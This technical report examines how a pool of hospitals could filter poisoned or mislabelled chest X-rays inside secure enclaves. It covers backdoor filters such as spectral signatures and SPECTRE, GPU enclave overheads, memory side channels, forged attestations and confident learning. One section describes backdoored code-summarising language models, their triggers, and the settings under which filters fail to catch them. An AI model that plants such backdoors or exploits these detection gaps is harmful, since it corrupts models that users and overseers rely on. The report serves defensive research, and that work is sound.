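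With 125 poisoned images, the spectral-signature filter removed 188 deer images, all of them clean, and the attack's success rate then rose from 63% to 83%. Hayase and colleagues attribute the rise to the loss of clean images, but chance may explain much of it, because each success rate comes from a single training run and the removal raised the poisoned share of the class only from 2.44% to 2.53%.

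SPECTRE also failed in some tests where the attacker put one of three pixels on each poisoned training image and used all three together at test time. With 125 poisoned images of dogs labelled as cats, SPECTRE removed only one, and the attack still succeeded 67% of the time. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had merged the poisoned and clean images at an earlier layer than the one they examined. Normal and pneumonia X-rays resemble each other much more than trucks resemble deer, so the dog and cat result may be the better guide for the hospitals.

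### Guessing the poison share

The researchers knew how many records to remove because they had planted the poison. The hospitals have to guess. Suppose they assume that 1% of each class is poisoned and remove 1.5 times that share. For the normal class, the filter removes

60,000 × 0.01 × 1.5 = 900 films

At best, these include all 200 planted films and 700 clean ones. In a clean pool, all 900 are clean. Other guesses give these results for the normal class:

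| Assumed share | Films removed | Planted films left, at best | Clean films removed, at best | Clean films removed from a clean pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 110 | 0 | 90 |
| 0.33% (the true share) | 300 | 0 | 100 | 300 |
| 1% | 900 | 0 | 700 | 900 |
| 5% | 4,500 | 0 | 4,300 | 4,500 |

The spectral-signature filter treats every class alike, so a 1% guess also removes 600 clean pneumonia films. SPECTRE can limit the loss to one class by choosing the class with the highest average outlier score. It chose correctly in every experiment where the attack succeeded more than a third of the time. But it always picks a class, so it would remove films even from a clean pool.

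Losing 900 of 60,000 films may barely reduce average accuracy. The networks that Tran and colleagues retrained after filtering still classified 92% to 93% of ordinary test images correctly. The harm to patients depends more on which films the filter removes.

### When an unusual hospital looks like poison

Suppose hospital D uses a different scanner, which shifts the representations of all its films by the same distance as the white square shifts the planted ones. D supplies a fifth of the pool, so its shift adds a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 × ‖Δ‖² = 0.16‖Δ‖². The planted films add 0.0033‖Δ‖², about 1/48 as much. The top singular vector would therefore align with the shift caused by D's scanner. D's films would typically score 16 times as high as films from the other hospitals, and nearly all of the 900 removed films could come from D.

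The network may not learn to distinguish scanners, because nobody trained it to. Tran and colleagues tested a similar case by merging cats and dogs into one class, "pets". In all eight runs with marked cars labelled as pets, the filter removed every marked image. When marked pets were labelled as cars, it missed at most six images per run. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 and still separated the poison with about 99.9% accuracy. They suggest that training does not push the network to learn differences between records that share a label.

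If 70% of D's patients have pneumonia and only 30% do elsewhere, signs of D's scanner help predict the label, and the network may learn them much as it learns a trigger. The merged classes were also large groups, which look less like poison than a small one does. If hospital B has 300 normal films from a portable machine, they make up 0.5% of the class, about the share one might expect of poison. The pets experiment counted how many poisoned images the filter missed, so it does not directly show whether the clean images the filter removed came from an unusual group.

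Chen, Carvalho and colleagues expected users to look at suspicious groups before acting. For images, they propose a mosaic of thumbnails and an average image of each group. One mosaic showed stop signs with a sticky note on them, all labelled as speed limits. For text, they list each group's main words. For one group of movie reviews labelled negative, the list began with the planted word "travelerthehorse" and also included "good" and "fun". With a mosaic, a radiologist could take a few seconds to tell portable X-rays from films with a white square, but the pool's terms forbid looking at the images.

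The retraining test can replace part of this inspection, because a new network should call the planted films "pneumonia" and most of the portable films "normal". The test can still fail because hospitals often use portable machines for patients too ill to move, so the remaining portable films may mostly show pneumonia. A network trained on those might call 175 of B's 300 normal portable films "pneumonia" and only 125 "normal". The ratio of "normal" to "pneumonia" calls is then 0.71, below the recommended cut-off of 1, so the code would reject all 300 sound films. Whoever sets the acceptance criteria should decide whether a pool may drop such patients.

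### Filtering by hospital or across the pool

The enclave can train one network on the whole pool and then score each hospital's representations separately. D's scanner matters less this way, because subtracting D's own average removes the shift it causes across all of D's films. The planted films also stand out more. If E has 12,000 films labelled normal, the 200 planted ones are 1.7% of that group, five times their share of the pooled class. In the CIFAR-10 tests, SPECTRE caught 59 of 62 poisoned images at a share of 1.2% but none of 15 at 0.3%. The comparison is rough, because 200 planted films provide more data for estimation than 15 poisoned images do.

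The assumed share now applies to each hospital. At 1%, the filter removes 180 normal films from each, so at least 20 planted films remain at E. The other four hospitals together lose 720 clean films. Filtering by hospital also fails if most of a contribution is bad. A free-rider's 20,000 dummy records may be so similar to one another that only a comparison with the other hospitals' films would expose them. The pool therefore needs both per-hospital and pool-wide filters, although running both removes more clean records. Citadel++ handles each owner's records in a separate component, so it would need a design change to allow pool-wide filtering.

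Federated learning has to filter by contributor because the records stay with their owners. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* uses a filter such as SPECTRE to exclude whole participants and trains a second model only on data from those that remain. Excluding hospital E this way would discard its other 19,800 films along with the planted ones.

In *SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026), each participant runs spectral signatures and activation clustering on its own data, then trains a small generator to imitate the suspicious records and sends the generator's parameters to the server. The server combines the generators, produces artificial suspicious images, and trains the finished model to give no confident answer on them. In tests on CIFAR-10 and a traffic-sign dataset, with up to 40% of participants malicious, this cut the attack's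 success rate to as little as 3.88% and kept ordinary accuracy above 91%. These figures are for the whole system and don't measure how many poisoned records the two filters found.

Wehbi and colleagues assume that malicious participants poison their data but still run the filters honestly. Attestation could replace the assumption of honest filtering with a requirement, because an enclave can prove that the agreed filter ran.

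### Tuning for code models and other text

The best recent evidence on language models comes from computer code. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026) poisoned a public dataset used to train models that summarise Python functions. They aimed to make the model respond to any function containing a trigger with a fixed sentence saying that the function loads safely from disk. The triggers were either a fixed piece of dead code, dead code that varied, or changes adapted to each function. Without a filter, all three types succeeded every time, even when only 1% of the training data carried the trigger.

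Earlier work on code had mostly scored records on ten singular vectors and removed 1.5 times the true share of poison. Le and colleagues tried 28 settings against nine combinations of trigger and poison share. They describe the usual setting as suboptimal in six of the nine, but in their results another setting lowered attack success in only five. The largest drop, from 100% to about 4%, came when the trigger was varied dead code and 5% of records were poisoned. With 10% poisoned, the same attack still succeeded 99% of the time under the best setting.

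The right number of singular vectors also depends on the poison share, which the hospitals don't know. At a 1% share, using ten or more vectors cut the attack's average success rate to 11%, compared with 98% for three or fewer. At 5% and 10%, three or fewer did slightly better. Le and colleagues suggest recognising a high poison share by checking whether the model scores far above published results on a test set that contains the same poison, but a private pool of X-rays has no published results to compare with.

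They also looked for a way to choose settings that took less computation than retraining a model for each one. The best predictor of success was the proportion of the remaining records that were clean, but computing it requires knowing which records are poisoned. The hospitals could therefore use it only on an open dataset that they had poisoned themselves, and would have to hope that the chosen setting also suited the hidden data.

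A smaller test used Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent language model for code with 1.5 billion parameters, at a 1% poisoning rate. Raising the number of singular vectors from 10 to 50 halved the success rates of two attacks, from 100% to 50% and from 25% to 12.5%. The fixed-trigger attack still succeeded every time.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues found all the poisoned reviews in a set of movie reviews, but they used a small classifier, and 10% of the negative reviews carried the same odd word. Data for fine-tuning a chatbot usually has prompts and answers but no class labels, so a filter that works class by class would have to treat the whole set, or each kind of task, as one class. A few legal questions among thousands of cooking questions might then stand out more than a trigger phrase does.

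## Running the filters on enclave CPUs and GPUs

A range check reads each record once, but a representation filter such as spectral signatures needs two full training runs, one before it scores the films and one after it removes the suspicious ones. Between the runs, the enclave has to store a representation of each of the hospitals' 100,000 films and decompose a matrix of these representations for each class.

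If each representation has 2,048 four-byte numbers, the full set takes up

100,000 × 2,048 × 4 bytes ≈ 0.82 GB

ResNet-50, a widely used image network, produces representations of this size. It needs roughly 4 billion multiplications to process a film of 224 × 224 pixels, and about three times as many to learn from it. With 30 training passes over the data, a rough estimate of the work is:

| Step | Multiplications, in trillions |
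|---|---|
| First training run | 36,000 |
| One pass to save the representations | 400 |
| Decomposition, both classes | 0.4 |
| Second training run | 36,000 |

The parties have to train one network anyway, so the filter roughly doubles the computation. Using a network already trained on other films would save the first run, but that network would not have learned to respond to the white square. Activation clustering's retraining test adds another training run for each group it examines.

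### From 128 MB to a whole GPU

Early SGX enclaves had 128 MB of protected memory, less than a sixth of what the representations take up. Careful code could work within this limit by reading the representations in batches and keeping only a running covariance matrix, which takes 17 MB. Training was harder because the enclave could not use a GPU and slowed down when it swapped encrypted memory in and out.

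CalTrain therefore split the network, running the first layers inside the enclave with the films and the rest outside on ordinary hardware. To test how much the intermediate results revealed, Gu and colleagues checked whether a second network could still recognise the images in them. In an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, some outputs of the first three layers still revealed the image, so they recommended keeping four layers inside. This added 8.1% to the training time. The overhead ranged from 6% with two convolutional layers inside to 22% with all ten. They ran these tests on a desktop processor, so the percentages don't include the slowdown from doing without a GPU.

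This split would not suit a representation filter, which uses a late layer, because the machine's operator could read or change the representations there. CalTrain avoided this for its own stored vectors by loading the whole trained network into a second enclave and running every record through it once. A filter could compute its representations the same way, but the published overheads cover only training.

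Training entirely on an enclave's CPU is possible but slow. Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* that it took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as GPU training for language models, and about 20 times as long for CIFAR-10. At the CIFAR-10 rate, a 20-minute GPU job would take nearly seven hours, which a pool that trains only once might accept. Their own system is much faster, with an overhead of 4.4% to 14.9%, because it sends the heavy computation to an unprotected GPU and rechecks a sample of the results in the enclave. However, it assumes that the company running the GPU may see the data, so it would expose hidden contributions to that company.

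Nvidia removed most of these limits by adding a confidential mode to its GPUs, starting with the generation that includes the H100. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain that a confidential virtual machine encrypts the data it sends to the GPU. The GPU decrypts the data in its own memory, because it can compute only on plaintext. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the representations would fill about 1% of it. Because Nvidia keeps most of the design closed, the researchers had to reconstruct it from patents and intercepted messages.

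In Citadel++, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a 12-layer language model on an H100 in confidential mode. Compared with an enclave on 12 virtual processor cores, the GPU cut the time to compute updates by 93.9% and the time to apply them by 96.9%. The sandbox that isolates the model owner's secret code added 3.6% overhead for this model at a batch size of 64, and up to 56.2% in other tests. Because the speedups compare a GPU with a CPU, measuring how much confidential mode itself slows the GPU requires running the same GPU with the mode on and off.

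### Overhead on a single GPU

Recent comparisons of this kind mostly measure language models answering prompts. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) covers the H100. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues tested the newer H200 in *ENCLAVEX* (2026), and Asad and Grunseid tested the B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

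| Source | GPU | Model and setup | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | H100 | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B | 11.5–20.2% |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | Llama 3.1 8B, batches of 1 to 64 | 35.0–62.8%, less with larger batches |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | Usually about 1% or less, at worst 6.5% |

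The slowdown varies widely because it comes mostly from communication between the processor and the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that arithmetic runs at almost full speed in confidential mode. However, each command to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer, and copying data to it was about 15 times slower, at 3.5 GB a second instead of 51.6. This slows a chatbot because it produces text one token at a time and returns each token to the processor. Standard software makes the GPU wait during that copy, but the modified software lets it continue working.

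A filter sends films in large batches and gets back one vector per film, so its overhead should be near the low end. Schambach and colleagues' results support this. The delay before the first token, during which the GPU processes the whole prompt, grew by 38.3% for the shortest prompts but only 11.2% for the longest.

None of these studies timed a poison filter in a GPU enclave. CACTEE's image test came closest because it ran a neural network over every picture on an H100, but that network counted objects. The time the hospitals would need therefore has to be estimated. Suppose one GPU normally trains on 2,500 films a second, so that 30 passes take 20 minutes. With 256 films and 600 commands per batch, the enclave's slower commands add about 84 seconds. The films take up 5 GB at one byte per pixel, and sending them again for every pass adds about 43 seconds. Training then takes about 22 minutes.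 The filter would add one more training run, about 15 seconds to save the representations, and a few seconds for the decomposition. Real software could be slower, but the hospitals could accept several times this delay.

### Overhead on several GPUs

A model that is too large for one GPU, or too slow to train on one, needs several GPUs that constantly exchange results. In the most common arrangement, each GPU trains on its own part of a batch, and the GPUs then combine their updates. In confidential mode, the sender must encrypt each message, and the receiver must decrypt it and check that nobody has altered it.

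*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts 4(n − 1) of these cryptographic operations each time n GPUs combine a set of updates. With four GPUs, ResNet-50 combines updates five times per training step and needs 60 operations, while GPT-2-XL, a language model, combines them 142 times and needs 1,704. A training step on four GPUs took 3.3 times as long as without TEEs for ResNet-50, 41.6 times for GPT-2-XL and 8.68 times on average across six models. Sending fewer, larger messages reduced the GPT-2-XL slowdown to 3.03 times.

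Lee and colleagues had to emulate this setup because Nvidia had not released the necessary drivers. They wrote their own encryption code for the GPUs and checked it against a real H100 in confidential mode, but only with a single GPU. Asad and Grunseid later measured eight B200s with Nvidia's own link encryption. Training a 41-billion-parameter model took 13% longer with 16-bit numbers and 24% longer with 8-bit numbers. The two teams also divided the work among the GPUs differently, so their results aren't directly comparable. The B200 figures are better evidence for new hardware because they come from a real system. However, Asad and Grunseid published them for a company, Confidential.ai, so an independent test would help.

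The hospitals can avoid the problem by training their classifier on one GPU, but a pool training a large language model can't. For that pool, the extra training run adds far more overhead than the encryption.

### When memory access reveals the flagged records

Encryption hides what is in memory, but an observer may still see which parts the program uses. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) describes how an attacker with physical access can learn which addresses an SGX enclave uses by tapping the connection between the processor and its memory.

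For a poison filter, those addresses can reveal which records it flagged. If the code copies films that pass into a new list and skips the others, the gaps show which films failed. Even without a tap, the cloud provider can see which films the enclave no longer requests if the second training run fetches encrypted films one at a time from the provider's storage. Running time can also leak information. SPECTRE, for example, repeats its cleaning step until no record stands out, so its running time depends on the data. An insider at the provider could pass such clues to hospital E, which would then know which of its planted films had failed, even if the official verdict was a single word.

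An oblivious algorithm prevents this by accessing the same memory addresses in the same order whatever the data contains. The second training run could read all 100,000 films but give flagged films a weight of 0 and the rest a weight of 1, so that only unflagged films affect the updates. If the filter flags 1,500 films, this wastes 1.5% of the run. The code must also exclude flagged films from any averages the network computes over a batch, or they will still influence the network. SPECTRE would have to run a fixed number of rounds.

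Ranking the scores needs similar care, because ordinary sorting moves data according to its values. A sorting network avoids this by making a fixed sequence of comparisons. It needs about 4.5 million comparisons to rank 60,000 scores, while an ordinary sort needs about 1 million, but either takes far less time than training. These are estimates for one simple filter, and hiding every access in a complete training system could add much more overhead. Chen and colleagues mention oblivious methods as a possible addition to Citadel++, but they leave side channels out of scope and don't report the overhead.

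Moving the work to a GPU removes some of the exposure. The GPU's memory is in the same package as its chip, so a tap on the server's memory connection would miss accesses to it. Nvidia also disables detailed timing and profiling tools in confidential mode, which Asad and Grunseid attribute to the risk of side channels. An observer could still see when data moves between the processor and the GPU, and how much.

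### Forged attestations

A signed verdict can be trusted only if the hardware's signing key stays secret. In late 2025, researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that place a device between a processor and its memory. SecurityWeek reported that the first two work only with the older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail works with DDR5, and therefore against the latest confidential virtual machines from Intel and AMD. Its developers extracted attestation keys from Intel machines and showed that the attack also undermines Nvidia GPU attestation, which relies on the virtual machine.

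Someone with such a key could run any program outside an enclave and sign a statement that the agreed filter had accepted hospital E's data. The signature would pass hospital A's check. The hospitals also rely on attestations when deciding whether to release their decryption keys, so the forger could read their films.

The chip makers do not plan to fix this. Intel's notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD took the same view and planned no mitigation, and that there was no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail in practice. The researchers recommended software countermeasures, but these are likely to be expensive.

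Hospital E would need an insider's help to get physical access to an enclave in a cloud provider's data centre, but it already has that access if it hosts the enclave itself. The pool should therefore not rely on verdicts from machines in a contributor's own building.

Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors that extracts the secret from which the chip derives its attestation key. The hospitals' verification rules should therefore also specify which processor generations they accept.

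### When two honest runs disagree

A computer rounds its results, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. In four-byte floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, because rounding loses the 1, but 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary between runs, and training carries the small differences forward through thousands of steps. Two untampered runs on the same films, with the same starting parameters, can therefore produce slightly different networks and rank borderline films differently.

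This matters most when a sharp limit decides the verdict. Suppose the pool rejects any contribution with more than 1% of its films above a certain score. For a hospital with 20,000 films, the limit is 200. One run might flag 200 and accept the contribution, while another flags 201 and rejects it. Both runs would have valid attestations, so the hospital could fairly ask why the rejection should count.

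Ge and colleagues faced a related problem when they compared GPU results with an enclave's recalculation. They had to tolerate small differences that occur without tampering, but someone tampering with the GPU's results could hide small manipulations within that tolerance. Their system sorts results into normal, ambiguous and rejected, and limits how much deviation can build up in the first two groups. They studied training updates, so their results don't show how often two runs of a poison filter would disagree.

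Confidential mode may add to the variation. Some software times several versions of a calculation and picks the fastest, but Asad and Grunseid found that the usual GPU timer is unreliable in this mode. Two runs might then pick versions that add numbers in different orders. Specifying the version in the attested configuration would remove this cause of variation.

The enclave can make the scoring step repeatable by saving the first network and the representations in encrypted form. If a hospital disputes its rejection, attested code on a CPU can recompute the scores in a fixed order. This would reveal a mistake in the scoring, but not whether another training run would have led to a different verdict. Checking that requires the enclave to train several networks and combine their scores, and each extra run takes about 22 minutes by the estimate above.

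If a hospital could request new runs until its contribution passed, the filter would be useless. A contribution that fails half the time has an 87.5% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, so the hospitals need to agree on the number of runs and how to combine their results before anyone uploads data.

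## Finding wrong labels without looking at the records

Most wrong labels in a hospital archive are honest mistakes, such as when a clerk picks the wrong code or software misreads a report. An outlier filter tends to miss them because the affected films share no mark, such as a white square, that would group them together. A mismatch between the label and the film is a better clue, and a network trained on other films can often detect it.

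Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, used this clue to estimate how many labels in a dataset are wrong, and which ones. Their method needs only the given labels and a model's predicted probabilities, so enclave code could run it unchanged. They tested it on public datasets such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, outside any enclave.

### Confident learning on 1,000 X-rays

Suppose the enclave checks 1,000 films, 600 labelled normal and 400 labelled pneumonia.

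1. The code splits the films at random into four groups, trains a network on three of them and uses it to predict the fourth. It repeats this until every film has a prediction from a network that never trained on it. A network that had trained on the film might have memorised its wrong label and would then agree with it.
2. It sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability of that class among the films that carry its label. Here the thresholds are 0.80 for normal and 0.70 for pneumonia.
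3. It counts each film under the class whose threshold the film reaches, or under the more probable class if it reaches both. A film labelled normal with a pneumonia probability of 0.75 counts as a likely error. A film with a pneumonia probability of 0.55 reaches neither threshold, so the code leaves it out.
4. It scales up the counts so that each row again adds up to the number of films with that label.
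5. It ranks the suspicious films and removes them or gives them less weight.

Steps 3 and 4 might give these numbers:

| Given label | Confidently normal | Confidently pneumonia | Neither | Scaled to normal | Scaled to pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (600 films) | 420 | 30 | 150 | 560 | 40 |
| Pneumonia (400 films) | 24 | 296 | 80 | 30 | 370 |

For example, 30 of the 450 films counted in the first row look like pneumonia, and 30/450 × 600 = 40. The estimated share of wrong labels is

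(40 + 30) / 1,000 = 7%

Dividing all four scaled counts by 1,000 gives the joint distribution of given and true labels. It also shows that films with pneumonia are mislabeled more often than normal ones. Of the about 410 films that truly show pneumonia, 40, or 10%, are labeled "normal", while only 5% of the truly normal films are labeled "pneumonia".

Each class has its own threshold because the network may be more confident about one class than the other. A cruder rule would flag every film whose more probable class differs from its label, including the one at 0.55.

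By default, Northcutt and colleagues remove only the films counted confidently in the wrong column, here 30 + 24 = 54. Another version removes the estimated number of mislabelled films from each class, here the 40 films labelled normal with the lowest probability of being normal and the 30 labelled pneumonia with the lowest probability of being pneumonia. Training then weights the remaining films slightly more to make up for the loss, by a factor of 590/560 = 1.05 for normal and 410/370 = 1.11 for pneumonia.

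### Two assumptions

The estimate assumes that errors depend only on a film's true class, so every pneumonia film would have the same 10% chance of a wrong label, whether the lung is solid white or has one faint shadow. In practice, how often readers disagree depends heavily on the film. In *COVID-19 pneumonia chest radiographic severity score*, radiologists and residents graded 1,208 films on a four-step scale. Their grades matched on 18% of the films and were two or three steps apart on 23%. Grading severity is harder than choosing between two labels, but a pool of chest films will contain many borderline cases for which "wrong label" has no clear meaning.

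The method also needs reasonably calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 80% of the films given a probability of 0.80 really belong to the class. It tolerates some error in these probabilities. Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds all the wrong labels and no others if the first assumption holds, each label is most common in its own class, and the network's errors never push a probability across its threshold. With a pneumonia threshold of 0.70, the network can underestimate a film's probability by up to 0.20 if the correct value is 0.90, but by only 0.02 if it is 0.72. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) finds that better calibration also helps in practice.

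### When hospitals follow different labelling rules

Hospitals may follow different rules when they label films. One may label them by what the radiologist sees, and another by the discharge diagnosis. Two sets of labels for the same films can also follow different rules, as with the chest X-rays used in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) published 112,000 chest X-rays with labels that software had extracted from medical records. Radiologists later reviewed about 30,000 of them for patches that look like pneumonia. A film can show such a patch even if the record never mentions pneumonia, so the two labels may differ without anyone having made a mistake.

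Doctors also disagree when they label from the same written reports. *Extraction of clinical data on major pulmonary diseases from unstructured radiologic reports* measured agreement among lung specialists with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For chest X-ray reports, kappa ranged from 0.384 to 0.941, depending on the disease and the hospital.

Suppose hospital D labels a film "pneumonia" only if a laboratory test confirms the infection, while the other four hospitals label from the film alone. D has 2,000 films, a tenth of its contribution, that show a suspicious patch but have no positive test, so it labelled them normal. A network trained mainly on the other hospitals' data gives these films a high pneumonia probability, and the code counts all 2,000 labels as errors. These labels are correct under D's rule, and deleting the films would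 remove D's most ambiguous cases.

The pooled estimate would mislead too. Suppose D labels as "normal" 25% of the films that the other hospitals would call pneumonia, and the rate elsewhere is 2%. If each hospital has the same number of such films, the pooled rate is 6.6%, which is too low for D and too high for the other four.

Some sites don't label a condition at all, so every positive case there wrongly counts as negative, as *One Round Is All You Need* (2026) notes for federated learning on medical images. In federated learning, a site's bad labels may become apparent only when the model gets worse, according to *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* (2026).

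An enclave could instead release the four scaled counts for each hospital. In ImageNet, confident learning estimated that 645 pictures of missiles were labeled as the broader class "projectile", which suggests overlapping definitions more than carelessness. Similarly, if 2,000 films fell in one cell of D's table, the other hospitals would have reason to ask D how it labels, without anyone opening a film. The counts alone can't show whether D follows a different rule or labels carelessly.

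### Random folds or a whole hospital

When the code splits films at random, each network trains on films from all five hospitals. The code can instead train a network on films from four hospitals and use it to predict the labels at the fifth, repeating this once for each hospital.

This choice matters for hospital E's planted films. With four random groups, each network trains on about 150 of the 200. It may learn that a white square means "normal" and then predict the false label for the other 50 with high confidence. A network trained only on hospitals A to D has no examples of the square, so it should classify most of the planted films as pneumonia. D's rule creates a similar problem, because a network that can recognise D's scanner may learn to predict the label that D would give.

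| Records | Random groups | Train on four hospitals, predict the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered clerical errors | Mostly flagged | Mostly flagged |
| D's films labelled under a different rule | Missed if the network recognises D's films | Flagged in bulk |
| E's planted films | Missed if the network learns the square | Mostly flagged |
| Sound films from an unfamiliar scanner | Mostly passed | Often flagged |

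The table follows from how the splits work and still needs to be tested on films with known errors. A clean-label poison would pass both versions because its labels are correct.

The time difference is small. Four random groups need as much computation as three full training runs, or 66 minutes at 22 minutes per run in a GPU enclave. Five hospital splits need as much as four runs, or 88 minutes. Interpreting the result is harder. D's different rule raises its share of flagged films by ten percentage points, while the poison raises E's by only one. An unfamiliar scanner could easily hide an increase that small.

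A hospital's result also depends on how well it labels its data. In *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO’s standardized methodology*, a pneumonia model's AUC was unexpectedly 5% to 11% higher on outside images than on images from its own source, because human readers agreed on a larger share of the outside images. AUC is 0.5 when a score separates two groups no better than chance and 1 when it separates them perfectly.

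### How often the flags are right

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) ran confident learning on ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. They then showed flagged examples to five paid workers each, and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it. Based on the confirmed errors, the average error rate was at least 3.3%.

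On average over the ten datasets, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags they checked. The share varied widely:

| Test set | Flagged | Confirmed wrong | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 275 | 54 | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2,235 | 585 | 26% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% |
| IMDB (movie reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 55% |
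| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 275 | 90% |

This confirmation step is impossible inside an enclave. If the code flagged 7,000 of the hospitals' 100,000 films and 51% of the flags were right, removing all the flagged films would discard about 3,400 correctly labelled ones, which would again tend to be the unusual ones. The false alarms in the audit included a close-up of part of an old sewing machine and a view of a runway from inside an aeroplane.

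The method also missed many errors. Experts reviewed a sample of ImageNet pictures, spending 67 seconds on each where the workers had spent 5, and judged the labels of 16% of the unflagged pictures wrong. Northcutt and colleagues concluded that the true error rate was closer to 20% than to the 6% they had first reported. In more than half of these unflagged errors, two labels fitted the picture. That is less of a problem when the only labels are "normal" and "pneumonia".

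### Newer detectors

Confident learning needs several extra training runs, which recent detectors are designed to avoid. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared many detectors on photographs and tables. No detector was best in every test, but one was consistently near the top. It saves the predicted probabilities for each record at every pass of a single training run, averages them, and compares the average for the given label with the highest average among the other labels. This works because networks usually learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions. Using predictions from separately trained networks did not consistently improve most detectors other than confident learning.

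Pickler and colleagues let every detector flag exactly as many records as there were wrong labels, a number the hospitals wouldn't know. Performance also varies greatly between datasets, even for strong pipelines built on confident learning, according to evidence cited in *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026). *Noisy Label Learning for Security Defects* (2022), which studied files labelled by whether they contain security flaws, concluded that the available methods could not yet be used on their own to find and clean wrong labels.

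*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for wrong labels using a finished model, even one that has memorised them. For each image, the code computes the gradient, which describes how each parameter would have to change to fit the label better. It compares the gradient's pattern with the average pattern for each class, and ignores the gradient's size because a memorised label produces a tiny gradient but the pattern remains. Then it tries the closest other label and flags the image if the pattern now fits better.

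Across 11 image settings with wrong labels, 94% of the labels this method flagged were wrong, compared with 85% for confident learning. But it found fewer of the errors, and its estimates averaged 74% of the true error rate, compared with 93% for confident learning. It did especially well when items had been labeled as a similar class, as when annotators confuse two diseases. On one such test its AUC was 0.935, compared with 0.691 for confident learning. When only 5% of labels were wrong, confident learning did better, with an AUC of 0.981 compared with 0.900. On text, this method's AUC averaged only 0.72.

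The method can also run without pooling the data. The owner computes 2K + 4 numbers per record for K classes, or eight per X-ray in the hospital example, and an auditor derives the flags from them. Li and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct images from the numbers, and its reconstructions were no closer to the originals than the average image of the class. The network still matched 0.67% of images to the right one among 1,000 candidates, nearly seven times the chance rate. The tests used open data outside an enclave and did not include backdoors. An enclave would add assurance that the owner hadn't invented the numbers.

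### Language models as label checkers

A language model can judge labels without first training on the pool. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) asked four models, with four prompts each, whether one text was consistent with another. They averaged the models' probabilities and compared the results with the labels in four public datasets. When the models disagreed with a label, two of the researchers judged the case without seeing the label or the models' answer.

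They found wrong labels in 6% to 21% of the examples. But the models disagreed with 18% to 39% of the labels, and in three of the four datasets the original label was right more often than the models. When the models were more than 95% confident, though, over two-thirds of the disagreements were human errors.

An enclave can only use a model that runs inside it, because sending hidden records to an outside service would expose them. The two small open models in the test were less consistent than the large commercial ones. When Nahum and colleagues changed the prompt, agreement between a model's own answers, measured by kappa, was 0.22 for Llama 3, 0.46 for Mistral and 0.71 for GPT-4. Those open models date from 2023 and 2024, so the hospitals would need to test current ones. They should also take confidence from the model's output probabilities, as Nahum and colleagues did. *Large Language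 Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025) warns that the confidence a model states in words can be unreliable.

A language model could compare each X-ray's label with the radiologist's report. The prompt would contain one labelling rule for all five hospitals, and every party could read the prompt beforehand. This check would catch E's planted films if their reports still described pneumonia, but an attacker who knew about the check would edit the reports too.

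### What to do with a flagged film

Cleaning matters most when the labels are mostly accurate, so a hospital that labels its data carefully is harmed more by a partner's wrong labels. *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise* describes networks trained on three collections of chest X-rays with some labels deliberately falsified. In a collection whose diagnoses a radiologist had confirmed by CT scan, falsifying 2% of the labels significantly lowered the AUC. In two public collections, falsifying up to 16% caused no significant drop. Doctors who checked a sample of the public labels found only 65% to 80% of them accurate, which may explain why the added errors made little difference.

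The enclave can return each flag only to the hospital that owns the film. If it flags 7% of D's films, D's radiologists have 1,400 to review. One reader would need 26 hours at 67 seconds per film, the pace of the ImageNet experts. D can correct real mistakes and explain its labelling rule, but hospital E could insist that all its labels are right. The flags also reveal a little about the other hospitals' data, since the network that produced them was trained on it.

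Automatic relabelling doesn't require anyone to read the records, but with two classes it helps only if more than half of the flagged labels are wrong. At the audit's average of 51%, changing 1,000 labels would correct 510 and introduce 490 new errors. Nahum and colleagues found that in datasets with many errors, changing labels worked better than removing examples when the models were very confident. The two approaches improved the trained model by up to 4%.

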